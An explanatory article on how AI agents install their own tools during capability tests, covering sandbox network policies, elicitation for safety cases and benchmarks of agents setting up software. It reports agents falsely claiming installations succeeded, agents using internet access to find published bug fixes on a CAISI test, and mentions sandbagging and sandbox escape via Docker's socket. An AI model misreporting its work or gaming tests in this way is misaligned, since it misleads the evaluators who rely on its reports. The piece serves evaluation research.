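# AI agents that install their own specialist tools, and how capability tests should allow for it

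## What self-installation is and why it matters for capability tests

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many agents work at a command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer, and can do much of what a programmer does there, including obtaining new software. Work in computer security and the sciences relies on specialist tools, which are programs made for one field. A port scanner lists the services that a machine offers to a network, a debugger pauses a running program so that an analyst can inspect it, and a sequence aligner lines up stretches of DNA to show where they match. Self-installation means that an agent, while carrying out a task, finds such a tool, downloads it, configures it and checks that it works.

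Capability tests, in which evaluators set a model tasks and score the results, have to allow for self-installation, and evaluators disagree about how. Some install the specialist tools before the test begins, while others give the agent a way to download software and let it choose what to install. If they choose badly, a model may fail because it lacks a program that anyone with a home internet connection could download within a minute, and a developer or regulator may then take the failure as a sign that the model is harmless.

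### An unfamiliar file

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a file called readings.dat, which holds a year of measurements from a weather station, and asks for the highest temperature in March. The file stores its numbers in binary, so a text viewer shows gibberish. The agent has to work out the file's format and then find a tool that can read it.

An agent's scaffold is the software around the model: its prompts, command line, memory, tools, and limits on how many steps it may take or how much text it may produce. Many engineers call this a "harness", and the AI developer Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clear up the confusion between them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the model and the scaffold together, so a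 score never measures the model alone.

The sandbox is the isolated computer environment in which the agent's commands run, usually a container or a virtual machine that separates them from the evaluator's other systems. The model normally runs somewhere else. In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the framework runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands in, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. An evaluator can therefore cut the sandbox off from the internet completely without stopping the model from running commands in it. AISI classifies isolation by which tools the model may use and whether it may run code, how hard it is to break out into the host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over a network. The network policy sets which outside connections are allowed, ranging from none to the open internet.

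The agent prints the first few bytes of the weather file and finds the letters HDF, which mark it as HDF5, a format scientists use for large tables of measurements. The sandbox has Python but nothing that reads HDF5.

If the network is open, the agent can type `pip install h5py`. Pip is a package manager, a program that installs other software and whatever that software depends on. Apt does the same on many Linux systems, and conda is popular in the sciences. Pip contacts a registry, the server that holds the packages, and downloads h5py and the numerical library it needs. The agent lists the file's contents to check that the reader works, finds a table of temperatures and answers the question. Installation can be harder than this. Apt usually requires administrator rights, and some packages have no ready-made version for the sandbox's processor, so the agent has to build them from source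 code.

An agent may also write a substitute for the tool. The HDF5 format has a public specification, and a model that learned enough of it in training could write a small Python parser that reads the header, follows the pointers to the temperature table, decompresses the blocks and turns the bytes into numbers. This takes many more steps than installing h5py. The parser may work on this file and break on the next one, and a small mistake about where a number starts can produce temperatures that look plausible and are wrong. Still, a correct answer by this route is good evidence of skill, arguably better than a correct answer with h5py. Whether writing a substitute is feasible depends on the tool. A good programmer can write a parser for one simple file in an afternoon, but a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into readable code, takes a team years, and no agent will write an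 equivalent in the middle of a task.

If the sandbox has no network access, the agent still identifies the format and runs the same `pip install` command, but the command fails because the sandbox cannot find the registry's address. The agent tries apt and then a direct download, which also fail. It starts writing a parser with what remains of its allowance, but runs out before the parser works. The transcript shows that the model recognised an obscure format and named the right tool at the first attempt, but it scores zero, the same as a model that could make nothing of the file and gave up.

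### From a zero to a safety argument

A wrong score of zero on a weather-file task harms nobody, but it becomes a problem when scores like it support an inability claim, a statement that a model cannot do some dangerous thing. Such claims usually appear in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template for cyberattacks, which shows where a missing program would undermine the argument.

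Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises that stand in for the real activity, and reports how the model scored on them. Goemans and colleagues accept failure on these tasks as evidence that the model would be poor at the real activity only if the tasks and test conditions represent the real situation. A sandbox with no network and no HDF5 reader meets that condition only if the attacker also has neither.

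Ordinary attackers have both. If the weather file were one that an attacker wanted to read, the attacker's agent would install h5py on the attacker's laptop and continue, and if the agent failed to install it, the attacker could do so by hand. The score of zero therefore depends on a closed network that practically no misuser will face, and it doesn't support a claim of inability. In *Safety Cases* (2024), inability means that a system is too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it openly and removed every restriction. A network policy is one of those restrictions. The argument also requires testers who are about as good as users at finding harmful strategies.

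Such a test lacks what evaluators call elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance before judging its abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet among the techniques, along with better prompts and scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues call it "prosaic underelicitation" when testers do too little of this, to distinguish it from sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. They also hold that the effort needed depends on the attacker in the risk model, so a test concerned with unskilled attackers can get by with modest elicitation. But a closed sandbox falls short of even that, because a beginner can type `pip install`.

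The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires developers who sign to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk scenario. They must also match the model's expected use, including its access to tools.

Evaluators can still learn something from a model's failure on a closed network. If the transcript shows that the model never worked out what the file was, an open network would probably not have helped. Some risk scenarios also involve isolated systems, such as a factory's control network with no route to the internet, though an attacker who reached one would normally bring tools. Evaluators who only want to compare two models for office work have less at stake. NAAIMES, an international network of government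 AI institutes, states in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that elicitation need only aim for the level the test's purpose requires, not the upper limit of a model's abilities.

Inability claims may also have a limited future. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on them and that later ones will need other arguments, because capable systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Until a developer concedes that a model has crossed one, though, the case for safety in that domain depends on low scores, and someone has to judge whether the scores are low because the model lacks the capability.

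### Two positions on what to install

Some people argue that package access is enough. A capable agent will fetch what it needs, so a pre-installed toolkit (specialist tools that the evaluator puts into the sandbox before the test begins) adds little. It may even do harm, because it locks in the evaluator's guesses about which tools the agent will and won't need. AISI acknowledges that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need during a complex task, though it says this to explain why it built a flexible sandbox, not to argue against installing tools in advance. The guesses also go out of date, since a toolkit assembled in January will lack tools released in June, and a newer model may prefer a method the evaluator did not foresee. The toolkit can also give the agent a hint. If the sandbox for the weather task contains one unusual program and that program reads HDF5, the agent no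 longer has to work out the format.

Members of this camp can add that installing software is part of the job. A security analyst who cannot get a scanner running is a worse analyst, and a test that installs the tools for the agent measures only part of what the agent would do in the real world.

Opponents of this approach want the tools installed beforehand, mostly for practical reasons. Pre-installation prevents avoidable failures, such as when a registry goes down, a maintainer renames a package, or a new release of one library breaks another. A run lost to one of these problems is no evidence of how well the agent understands security or biology. Pre-installation also leaves more room for the task itself, because the scaffold limits the agent's steps or output and every command used to fix a dependency counts toward that limit.

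Self-installation can also make tests harder to reproduce. Unless someone pins the versions, pip downloads whatever is current that day, so two evaluators who run the same test a month apart may be running different software. The Code of Practice lists reproducibility as a requirement for rigorous evaluation. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework* (2026) argues that without a shared standard, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or from choices in the framework around it. Which tools are in the sandbox is one of those choices.

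For people who run security tests, the strongest argument for pre-installing tools is probably that it lets them close the network. An agent with an internet connection can look up the answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found this happening on a test in which agents repair old bugs in public software. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed, but in some runs agents also used it to find the repair that a human had already published. NAAIMES accordingly advises evaluators to switch off internet access where it is not essential, though its guidance covers automated tests generally and leaves the particular problems of agents to other documents. Internet access is also a safety risk. AISI names accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern with agent tests, and an agent with a network scanner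 and an open connection could reach a lot of infrastructure.

Much of the dispute comes from people testing for different purposes. According to NAAIMES, evaluators should always score different models in the same way, but how strictly they standardise the conditions in which models answer depends on what they want to learn. An evaluator ranking ten models against each other has good reason to give them all the same frozen toolkit. But to support a claim that a model is unable to do something, an evaluator has to consider what tools a misuser could install, and a frozen toolkit is adequate only if it happens to include every tool that matters. The Code of Practice asks for both reproducible tests and tool access that matches real use, so evaluators working under it have to meet both needs at once.

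A test can supply tools and also let the agent install more. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent attacks realistic practice networks, starts the agent off with a large toolkit of scanners, password-auditing programs and exploit frameworks, and lets it add more with apt and pip during the run. The sandbox therefore needs a route to a package registry, either over the public internet or through a mirror, which is a copy of the registry (or a caching go-between) that the evaluator runs.

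### Three questions that get run together

Arguments between the two camps often stall because they are asking different questions. Whether an agent can install a tool depends on its skill at picking the right package, reading error messages and resolving version conflicts. It also depends on permissions, since even the most skilled agent can't install a tool if the sandbox doesn't provide the administrator rights or network access it needs. A fair check gives the agent a working connection, tells it which tool to install and checks whether the tool runs at the end.

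An agent that can install a tool may not think to do so without a hint. A model able to set up h5py might instead start writing its own parser, or report that the file is corrupt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates capabilities, which are skills, from propensities, and trying to install a tool unprompted seems more like a propensity. The difference matters for misuse because a human working with the agent can suggest installing a tool in one sentence, so a test in which the agent never thought of it will understate what the two could do together. For an agent working alone, the omission is a real limitation, at least until someone adds the suggestion to its prompt.

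Installing a tool may not change the result. An agent might use h5py to read temperatures without trouble, then report them as Celsius when the station logged them in kelvin. Or the agent's own parser might work, in which case h5py would have saved steps but left the score the same. Measuring the tool's effect requires running the same tasks with and without it, using the same model and limits. Comparisons of agents with and without security toolkits do this, but on their own they cannot show whether an agent could have installed the toolkit itself.

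Mixing these up leads to wrong conclusions in both directions. An evaluator who watches agents install packages with ease may conclude that a pre-installed toolkit is pointless, although the agents may be using a third of their allowance on setup or choosing a worse tool than an expert would. Another evaluator adds a toolkit, sees the score rise and concludes that the model could not have installed the tools itself, when it may never have tried, or may have tried and been blocked by a closed network. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken, and it recommends that evaluators prepare a reference solution, a known answer that passes the scoring, to prove that the task is solvable. For the weather file, an evaluator could write one in five minutes on a laptop that already has h5py, but that would not show that the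 task can be solved in the sandbox. The reference solution has to run inside the sandbox, with the agent's permissions and network access.

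## What each kind of network access lets an agent install

A reference solution for the weather file has to install h5py in the sandbox. `pip install h5py` does this in several steps, and a network policy or a missing permission can stop it at any of them. Each kind of failure looks different in a transcript.

### The steps of one installation

Pip first looks up the numerical address of pypi.org, the public registry for Python packages (PyPI). On a closed network this lookup usually fails. If it succeeds, pip fetches the list of h5py files and picks one that fits the sandbox's processor and version of Python. It also reads which other packages h5py depends on, chiefly the numerical library NumPy, and looks for a set of compatible versions. Security and science tools can have dozens of dependencies. If two of them require conflicting versions of a third, pip stops with an error, even on an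 open network.

PyPI lists its packages at pypi.org but keeps most of the files at files.pythonhosted.org. If an evaluator permits only pypi.org, pip finds the package and prints the version it has chosen, but then fails to download it. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, part of the manual for Hawk, the platform the nonprofit METR uses to test AI models, includes both hosts in its example settings.

If PyPI has no ready-built file for the sandbox's processor, pip downloads the source code and compiles it. Compiling h5py takes a C compiler and the HDF5 development files, which on Debian and Ubuntu normally come through apt, from other servers. A rule that allows only the two Python hosts would therefore let an agent install the ready-built h5py but not the compiled one. Compiling can also use up a time limit, because a build starts many small programs one after another. On one of Hawk's locked-down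 settings, each program start waits until the system has recorded it. METR measured about 35 starts a second there on half a processor, compared with about 410 on a setting without the wait.

Some packages also run scripts during installation. Apt packages can run theirs with administrator rights, and npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, can run scripts written by the package's author. These scripts may download more files from sites outside the registry. The sandbox program sboxd separates the download step from the scripts so that it can isolate them, but a script that tries to download another file would then fail.

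The agent still has to configure the tool and test it. H5py needs no configuration, and opening readings.dat is enough to test it. Other tools need a licence key, a reference database or a path to a library. When pip reports success, the files are in place, but the tool may still not run.

### Which methods need administrator rights

Pip can install into a folder the user owns, so it needs no administrator rights, but recent versions of Debian and Ubuntu block it from changing the system's own Python. In a tutorial from Collabnix, a site about Docker and containers, an agent asked to install a small library runs into this block, repeats the command with the flag `--break-system-packages` and succeeds. When the tutorial's author then blocks pypi.org, the agent has no similar workaround.

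Apt needs administrator rights because it writes to system folders. It also needs an up-to-date list of packages. Container image builders often delete this list to save space, so an agent that runs `apt install` before `apt update` may get a "package not found" error for a common package. Without administrator rights, an agent can sometimes download the package file directly and unpack it in its own folder, which works for simple programs.

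Conda installs everything in its own folder and needs no administrator rights. It also supplies compiled libraries that pip expects to find on the system, including HDF5. But if conda isn't already in the sandbox, the agent has to download its installer from another site.

`git clone` copies a project's source code, usually from GitHub. It does not need administrator rights, but it also does not find dependencies or compile anything, so the agent does both with the other tools. Many projects publish ready-built programs as separate downloads, which can be hosted at different addresses from the code.

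A container image holds a tool together with all the files it needs, so the agent can skip most of the steps above. But the agent needs container software in its sandbox to run the image, and the usual kind, Docker, works through a service with administrator rights. *Sandboxing*, the AI Security Institute's current manual page for Inspect, warns that access to Docker's control socket can give an agent access to the host computer. Evaluators therefore have good reason to pull images themselves before the test.

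Tests with the same network policy can differ in whether the agent has administrator rights. Harbor, the software that runs the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, lets a task set which system user the agent runs as, according to its *Core Concepts*. Meridian Labs documents an Inspect add-on for the cloud service Daytona in which the agent is an ordinary user who can take on administrator rights without a password. Under Hawk's strict level, the agent can be the administrator, but that account keeps only a few of its usual powers.

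### Five network policies

With no network, the agent has only the software in the image and whatever it can write. Evaluators and product developers often install tools while the network is open and close it before the agent starts, so the agent in effect has a pre-installed toolkit. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes this arrangement for the cloud version of Codex, the company's coding agent, where set-up scripts have full internet access and the agent has none by default. In the thread *CODEX don't allow apt-get* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that he could not install a programming kit from the terminal, and another user pointed him to the set-up script.

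A registry mirror gives the agent more choice. *Why Agent-Driven Package Installs Are a Supply Chain Risk*, a blog post from the vendor Novita AI, shows how an evaluator can change a line in pip's settings so that pip contacts the mirror. NVIDIA's sandbox OpenShell can also let pip contact the registry while blocking the agent's other programs. A PyPI mirror doesn't provide apt packages, and neither PyPI nor apt mirrors hold the many security tools that exist only as source code on GitHub.

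A tool may not work even if the mirror holds it. Suppose an agent has to sort a folder of suspicious files, and its sandbox can reach only a mirror of Ubuntu's packages. The agent runs `apt install clamav`, and the mirror delivers ClamAV, a free virus scanner, with its dependencies. But ClamAV recognises viruses by comparing files with a set of definitions, which it downloads from database.clamav.net. Ubuntu's *Allowlist*, which lists the addresses a firewall must permit for one of Ubuntu's server packages, has a separate entry for this site. The download fails, and the scanner exits with an error because it has no definitions. The transcript shows a successful installation followed by a broken tool, which a hurried reader could mistake for the agent's error. The evaluator can prevent this by putting the definitions in the image or by permitting the extra site.

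A third policy is a list of permitted domains, and these lists get long. *Domains Contacted During Installation*, from the security company OPSWAT, has separate groups of hosts for Python packages, Ubuntu and Debian packages, and Docker images, all for one product. NVIDIA counts 26 hosts for one of its software projects. The coding tool Kiro offers a ready-made list of dozens of domains that includes all of github.com, so it allows access to much more than packages.

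Hawk matches each host on its list of permitted hosts by exact name, so permitting hf.co, an address of the model library Hugging Face, leaves out two other hosts that a download from there needs. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that a forgotten host appears as a failed connection during the test, with no error from Hawk itself.

Filters can also stop a program from reaching a host on the allowed list. Under the strict level, Hawk normally sends traffic for named hosts through a proxy, a go-between that checks each request. Programs that ignore the proxy settings cannot connect, and METR gives Java programs and the remote-login tool ssh as examples. Maven, the most common package manager for Java, would probably need manual configuration. By default, the proxy lets an agent clone code from GitHub but not upload any. The filter in Docker's *Network policies* lets only web traffic reach outside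 services, so an agent could install a network scanner but not use it to scan an outside address.

With cached web access, an agent can read stored copies of web pages, usually through a search tool that runs outside the sandbox and that pip cannot use. The agent can look up the HDF5 specification or the name of the right package and retype a short script from a page, but it can't copy a compiled program this way. Cached access would be much more useful for writing a parser for the weather file than for installing h5py.

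An open network removes only the barriers set by the network policy. Installs can still fail because of version conflicts, missing permissions or registries that are down. Some sandboxes also limit the amount of data transferred. METR's documentation for one type of virtual machine puts the limit at about 8 gigabytes in and out over the machine's life, after which the platform ends the run. An agent that downloads a large genetic database could hit that limit even with every site open to it. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions, can run on an open network. Inspect Evals' *Cybench* adapts it for Inspect.

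| Network policy | What the agent can install | What breaks | Where published settings use or allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Package files already in the image, and code it writes itself | Pip, apt, conda, `git clone` and image downloads | The Docker configuration that Inspect generates; Hawk, unless someone opts in |
| Registry mirror only | Packages in the mirror whose dependencies are there too | Tools found only on GitHub; tools like ClamAV that need data from another site; package types the mirror lacks | OpenShell, with an internal registry in place of PyPI |
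| List of permitted domains | Packages for which every necessary host is on the list | Downloads from a forgotten host; programs that ignore the proxy; traffic other than web requests | Hawk with named hosts; Harbor's allowlist mode; Cybench on Kubernetes, with a filter |
| Cached web access | Short scripts that the agent retypes | All package managers; compiled programs | A search tool outside a closed sandbox, if it returns stored pages |
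| Open internet | Almost anything its rights allow | Version conflicts, registry failures, steps that need rights the agent lacks | Cybench on Docker; CAISI's bug-repair test; Hawk tasks with full access |

### Inspect and Cybench

A reader cannot tell from the name of a testing framework which row of the table applies. AISI released Inspect's sandboxing toolkit with three plugins. One uses Docker Compose, which sets up one or several containers from a configuration file. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and the third uses Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect's current manual lists eight sandbox options. Two are built in, and one of those, "local", provides no sandbox.

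An evaluator can open the network by accident. If the evaluator supplies no Compose file, Inspect generates one that cuts the running container off from the network. Software that the evaluator installed while building the image is still available, but the agent cannot add any. If the evaluator writes a Compose file, perhaps only to give the container more memory, it replaces the generated one. The line that closes the network is then lost, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default. The AI Security Institute advises evaluators to repeat that line in their own file unless the test needs a network. The line does not affect Inspect's web search tool, which runs outside the sandbox. An agent without network access in its sandbox may therefore still have live web search, so evaluators should report the two settings separately.

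Inspect's version of Cybench gives the agent a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testers, and lets it install any software. The Docker option leaves the network unrestricted, while the Kubernetes option lets the evaluator choose which domains the agent can reach. The documentation gives Kubernetes as the default in its security warning, but Docker in the heading of the Docker section and the list of parameters. Docker won't run until the evaluator sets a variable acknowledging the risks, so nobody should end up with the open network entirely by accident. Since June 2026, evaluators can also use other sandbox providers, whose defaults differ. E2B, for example, leaves internet access on unless the customer turns it off.

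Two developers could report Cybench scores in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, after giving their agents different access to software. A reader can compare the scores only if the cards state the provider, the permitted domains and any search tools. Kali's pre-installed tools make the difference smaller than it would be on a bare machine, though access could still affect whether an agent solves a challenge that needs an unusual Python library.

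Inspect's Cybench includes reference solutions for some challenges, and Inspect can run these under the chosen network policy before any model attempts the challenges. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* describes the package that does this. The package uses one file for the test and another for its infrastructure, and it can produce variants of a test that differ in the agent's prompt or in what the agent can use.

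### Hawk and Terminal-Bench

METR's older task standard lets each task set its own network access. The agent works offline unless the task's code requests full internet access. Hawk keeps that arrangement at its standard level. At the strict level, the person who sets up the group of tasks decides, and their list of hosts replaces the task's own list. One of METR's sample configurations groups an audio-classification task that has no internet access with a task about who wrote conference papers that has full access. An average score across such a group would mix the top and bottom rows of the table.

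The sandbox's rules do not apply to tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers, such as web search and code execution. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as having 89 tasks in 16 categories, including security and scientific computing. The paper's phrase "isolated Docker containers" does not show whether an agent can install anything, because a container can be isolated from its host and still have network access. The benchmark's own agent, Terminus, has no tools except a terminal, according to Terminal-Bench (2025). Any specialist tool therefore has to be in the task's image, or Terminus has to install it.

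The network may also have to be open after the agent finishes. Terminal-Bench tasks are meant to leave the software that checks the answers out of the image, and a script then installs it once the agent's run is over. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists as a limitation that some tasks need the internet at that point and that a brief network failure can interfere. Closing the network for the whole run could therefore break the scoring and record a failure for an agent that solved the task.

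Harbor lets task authors set separate network rules for the environment, the agent's run and the scoring. Harbor's *Network Policy* gives the example of installing a coding agent with the network open, then blocking every address except the model developer's. Because each task has its own rules, a reader has to check the task's settings to find out what an agent could install. Harbor will not start a run if the sandbox provider cannot enforce the chosen policy.

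A list of permitted hosts can easily omit one that an install needs. Harbor's sample configuration permits pypi.org and OpenAI's model service during the agent's run, and Harbor treats a plain host name as an exact match. The sample is meant to show the format, but if someone copied it, pip would find h5py and fail to download it because files.pythonhosted.org isn't on the list. The Terminal-Bench team lists a missing dependency among the possible causes when no leading agent can solve a task.

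### Tools that install and still fail

An agent can have full network access, install the right tool and still be unable to use it, because the sandbox restricts what programs may do. This affects security tools most. On one of Hawk's hardened virtual machines, a debugger can attach only to a program it started, so the agent cannot inspect one already running. Programs built for older 32-bit processors, which are common in hacking challenges, do not start unless the evaluator chooses a variant that supports them.

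Port scanners can fail without giving an error. When a sandbox of this type has full internet access through Hawk's proxy, the proxy accepts each connection before reaching the destination, so a scanner reports every port as open. An agent that trusted the scan would waste steps on services that don't exist, and this would look like poor judgement in its transcript. METR directs evaluators to another type of sandbox if their tasks need more network access than this.

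## How well agents install and configure software

Even with an open network and the right permissions, an agent needs skill to install software. In 2026, several research teams measured that skill by asking agents to get a piece of software working on a nearly bare machine. The best scores range from 37.5 to 94 percent, partly because the teams define "working" differently.

### Four standards for a working installation

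Evaluators could check an installation of h5py, the package that reads the weather file, in several ways. One could count it as a success if pip's exit code, a number pip returns when it finishes, shows no error. A stricter evaluator would check that Python can import h5py. A third might run the tests that h5py's developers ship with it, and a fourth would ask the agent for the highest temperature in March and compare the answer with the true figure. An installation can pass any of these checks and fail the next one.

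The early benchmarks used lenient checks. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Installamatic (2024) covered 40 Python projects and counted successful builds. EnvBench (2025) covered 994 projects in Python and in languages that run on Java's virtual machine. For Python, it uses a program that reads the source code and lists the imports it can't find on the machine, so none of the project's code has to run.

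Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SETUPX*, measured how much the import check misses by having several agents set up 100 of EnvBench's Python projects. After EnvBench's own agent had finished, 90 percent of the projects passed the import check, but only 38 percent passed when a second agent went into the sandbox and tried to load the dependencies.

ResearchEnvBench shows the same drop in success from one stage of setup to the next. Its 44 tasks are AI research projects, nearly all of which need a graphics card, and the agents start in a container that has the card's drivers but no AI software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Sonnet 4.5, got the main AI library to recognise the card in 41 of 44 projects. It got the project's own program to run on one card in only 18 of 43, and on several cards in 12 of the 32 projects that support this. The other three agents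 Wang and colleagues tested did about the same, getting 34 to 38 percent of eligible projects to run on several cards. Codex left the fewest missing imports but was the worst at getting the card recognised.

Running a project's tests is a stricter standard, but a test may fail because of a fault in the project rather than the setup, so evaluators must decide how to treat failures. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts a setup as successful if the tests start, run to the end and print a report, whatever the results. On 112 versions of popular projects in nine programming languages, its agent succeeded 75 percent of the time with DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 46 percent with GPT-4o-mini, both already old models by 2026. A language model judged whether each run met the standard, and it agreed with human experts on 98 percent of 460 runs.

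*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest check. It has 51 tasks drawn from research published between 2008 and 2025. For each task, the agent gets a paper, its code and a new cloud machine with administrator rights but no graphics drivers. The agent has between 10 and 60 minutes and may not use Docker. A hidden script then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output. The researchers wrote a reference solution for every task, and all 51 passed on a fresh machine.

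GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51 percent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 47 percent, Gemini-3.1-Pro 27.5 percent, Grok-4.20 12 percent and GPT-5.4-Mini 8 percent. A check for crashes, missing packages and compilation errors would have caught 82 of the 181 failures. In the other 99, the software seemed to run but did not produce what the experiment required.

Even DeployBench does not fully check whether scientific results are correct. One of its tasks concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. The hidden script trains on 64 examples for three steps and checks for new, non-empty output files. This catches a missing library, but not one that installs properly and computes slightly wrong numbers.

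Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the software, models and time limits differ. Comparisons within ResearchEnvBench and SetupX are better evidence that scores fall as the standard for success rises, because the same agents set up the same projects within each.

### Specialist tools, and how much the scaffold matters

Most of these benchmarks ask the agent to set up a project so that its code runs. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) comes closer to self-installation, because its agents have to install a specialist tool and then use it on a separate project. Its benchmark, AnalysisBench, pairs seven tools with ten projects to make 35 tasks. The tools include AFL++, a fuzzer that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes, and KLEE, which works out inputs that send a program down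 different paths. To pass, the agent has to leave results that refer to the project, such as warnings about its files. The researchers inspected these results by hand.

In one successful run, much of the work came after the download. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 had to apply KLEE to masscan, a port scanner. It spent 14 of its 29 steps finding and installing the libraries KLEE needs. It then picked a function that reads network addresses, compiled the code into the format KLEE accepts, and ran the analysis. The whole job took 12 minutes and cost 39 cents.

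Results on AnalysisBench depend heavily on the scaffold. With Gemini-3-Flash, confirmed success was 23 percent in a scaffold that writes complete scripts in advance, 63 percent in a simple command-line scaffold, and 94 percent in AnalysisAgent, which the researchers designed for the purpose. AnalysisAgent makes the agent work in fixed stages, shortens long error logs to the lines that matter, and requires evidence from a separate model call before the agent may stop. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the evidence check cut confirmed success from 89 to 69 percent, and giving the agent the raw logs cut it to 51 percent. Each of these figures comes from a single run through the 35 tasks, so the exact values are uncertain.

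A record of past fixes also helps. EnvPilot searches 667 short notes that a model distilled from earlier installation attempts. Over three repeats, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 74 percent with the notes and 62 percent without them. SetupX has a similar library, and takes a snapshot of the sandbox before it tries a fix so it can undo a failed one. It scored 92 percent with the library and 82 percent without, compared with 73 percent for Claude Code on the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus. Zhou and colleagues judged these runs with their own system, in which one agent looks for faults in the finished sandbox and another checks each reported fault. This may have given SetupX some advantage, because the judging agents also ran on Qwen3.5-Plus and SetupX has a built-in checker that also looks for failures caused by the setup. When Zhou and colleagues switched SetupX to Claude Opus 4.6, a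 more expensive model, the score stayed at 92 percent.

| Benchmark | Software to set up | What counts as success | Confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchEnvBench, Wang and colleagues | 44 AI research projects | The project's own program runs on one graphics card, or on several | 42–49% on one card, 34–38% on several |
| SetupX, Zhou and colleagues | 100 Python projects | No fault found by one agent survives a check by another | 92% for SetupX, 73% for Claude Code |
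| EnvPilot, Chen and colleagues | 112 versions of projects in nine languages | The project's tests run to the end | 75% with DeepSeek-V3-0324, 46% with GPT-4o-mini |
| DeployBench, Wang and colleagues | 51 pieces of research software | A hidden script runs an experiment and finds the expected output | 8–51%, depending on the model |
| AnalysisBench, Bouzenia and colleagues | 35 pairs of an analysis tool and a project | The tool produces results about the project | 3–94%, depending on the scaffold and model |

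These scores probably understate how well agents install everyday packages. Bouzenia and colleagues excluded tools that a simple package command can install. Nmap, a port scanner, would not have qualified because it takes only `apt install nmap` on Debian or Ubuntu. In the SetupX paper, agents came close to 100 percent on the easiest of the three groups of projects, and SetupX itself reached 79 percent on the hardest. Models newer than those in the table are now available and would probably do better.

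### Agents that report success when the tool doesn't work

Agents often report wrongly that they have installed everything, and an evaluator who believes them may blame a later failure on the model's grasp of the subject. On AnalysisBench, agents using a simple command-line scaffold claimed success on every task with both GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the researchers could confirm only 9 percent of the tasks with GPT-5-nano and 57 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Some agents had only printed the tool's version number or help page, and others had run the tool on a tiny example instead of the project.

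The agent itself decided to stop in 102 of the 181 failed runs on DeployBench. Wang and colleagues had told the agents to write a short report with a status of success, partial or failed. The agent reported success in 60 of the 102 runs, including every failed run that GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Gemini-3.1-Pro chose to end. A status of "partial" was a much more reliable warning, since only one of the 33 runs that stopped with that status passed the hidden check.

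In the AdaLoRA task, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own package, tested it on a toy model it had written, and reported success when the test passed. The hidden script then failed immediately because the paper's experiment needs a Hugging Face library that the agent had not installed. The agent's instructions were partly to blame, because they called for "a simple smoke test" and ruled out running the full experiments, and a test on a toy model could count as a smoke test. However, they also required the agent to install the dependencies, and the code it was given included the file that runs the experiment.

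Agents differ in how readily they claim things they haven't checked. In ResearchEnvBench, agents must report what the finished environment can do. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made 20 false claims, such as that the graphics card would work, and Codex made four. Codex was no better at installation, but Wang and colleagues found that it often left a field blank when unsure, while the other agents tended to write "ok" after a clean installation log.

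Agents can also succeed without recognising it. In one AnalysisBench run, an agent applied a static analyser, which searches code for bugs without running it, to the download program curl and obtained three genuine warnings. It then concluded from a misleading status message that the sandbox had broken. It had already lost 17 of its 25 steps because it ran two package-manager commands at once and they blocked each other.

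An evaluator who wants to know whether a tool was available during a run should start the tool in the finished sandbox and give it a real input, because the agent's closing summary isn't enough evidence.

### Why installations fail

The teams categorize failures differently, and some of their counts are rough. For DeployBench, a diagnostic agent inspected each failed machine, and the researchers searched its reports for keywords. This method found graphics-card trouble in 23 tasks, although only 22 need a graphics card. On 50 of the 51 tasks, at least one model failed, and most of those tasks involved more than one kind of problem.

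Version problems are common. In DeployBench, 41 of the 50 tasks involve problems with packages or their versions. In EnvPilot's best trial, 15 of the 25 remaining failures came from a language or build tool in the wrong version, or from a tool that the agent had installed but that later commands couldn't find. A package manager can install the wrong version without reporting an error. In one of EnvPilot's comparisons, an agent without the notes used apt to install Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and got version 12 for a project that needs version 20. A poor repair can make things worse. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that hit a version conflict, repeated much the same command, and then switched to pip, which installed different versions and caused a string of new errors.

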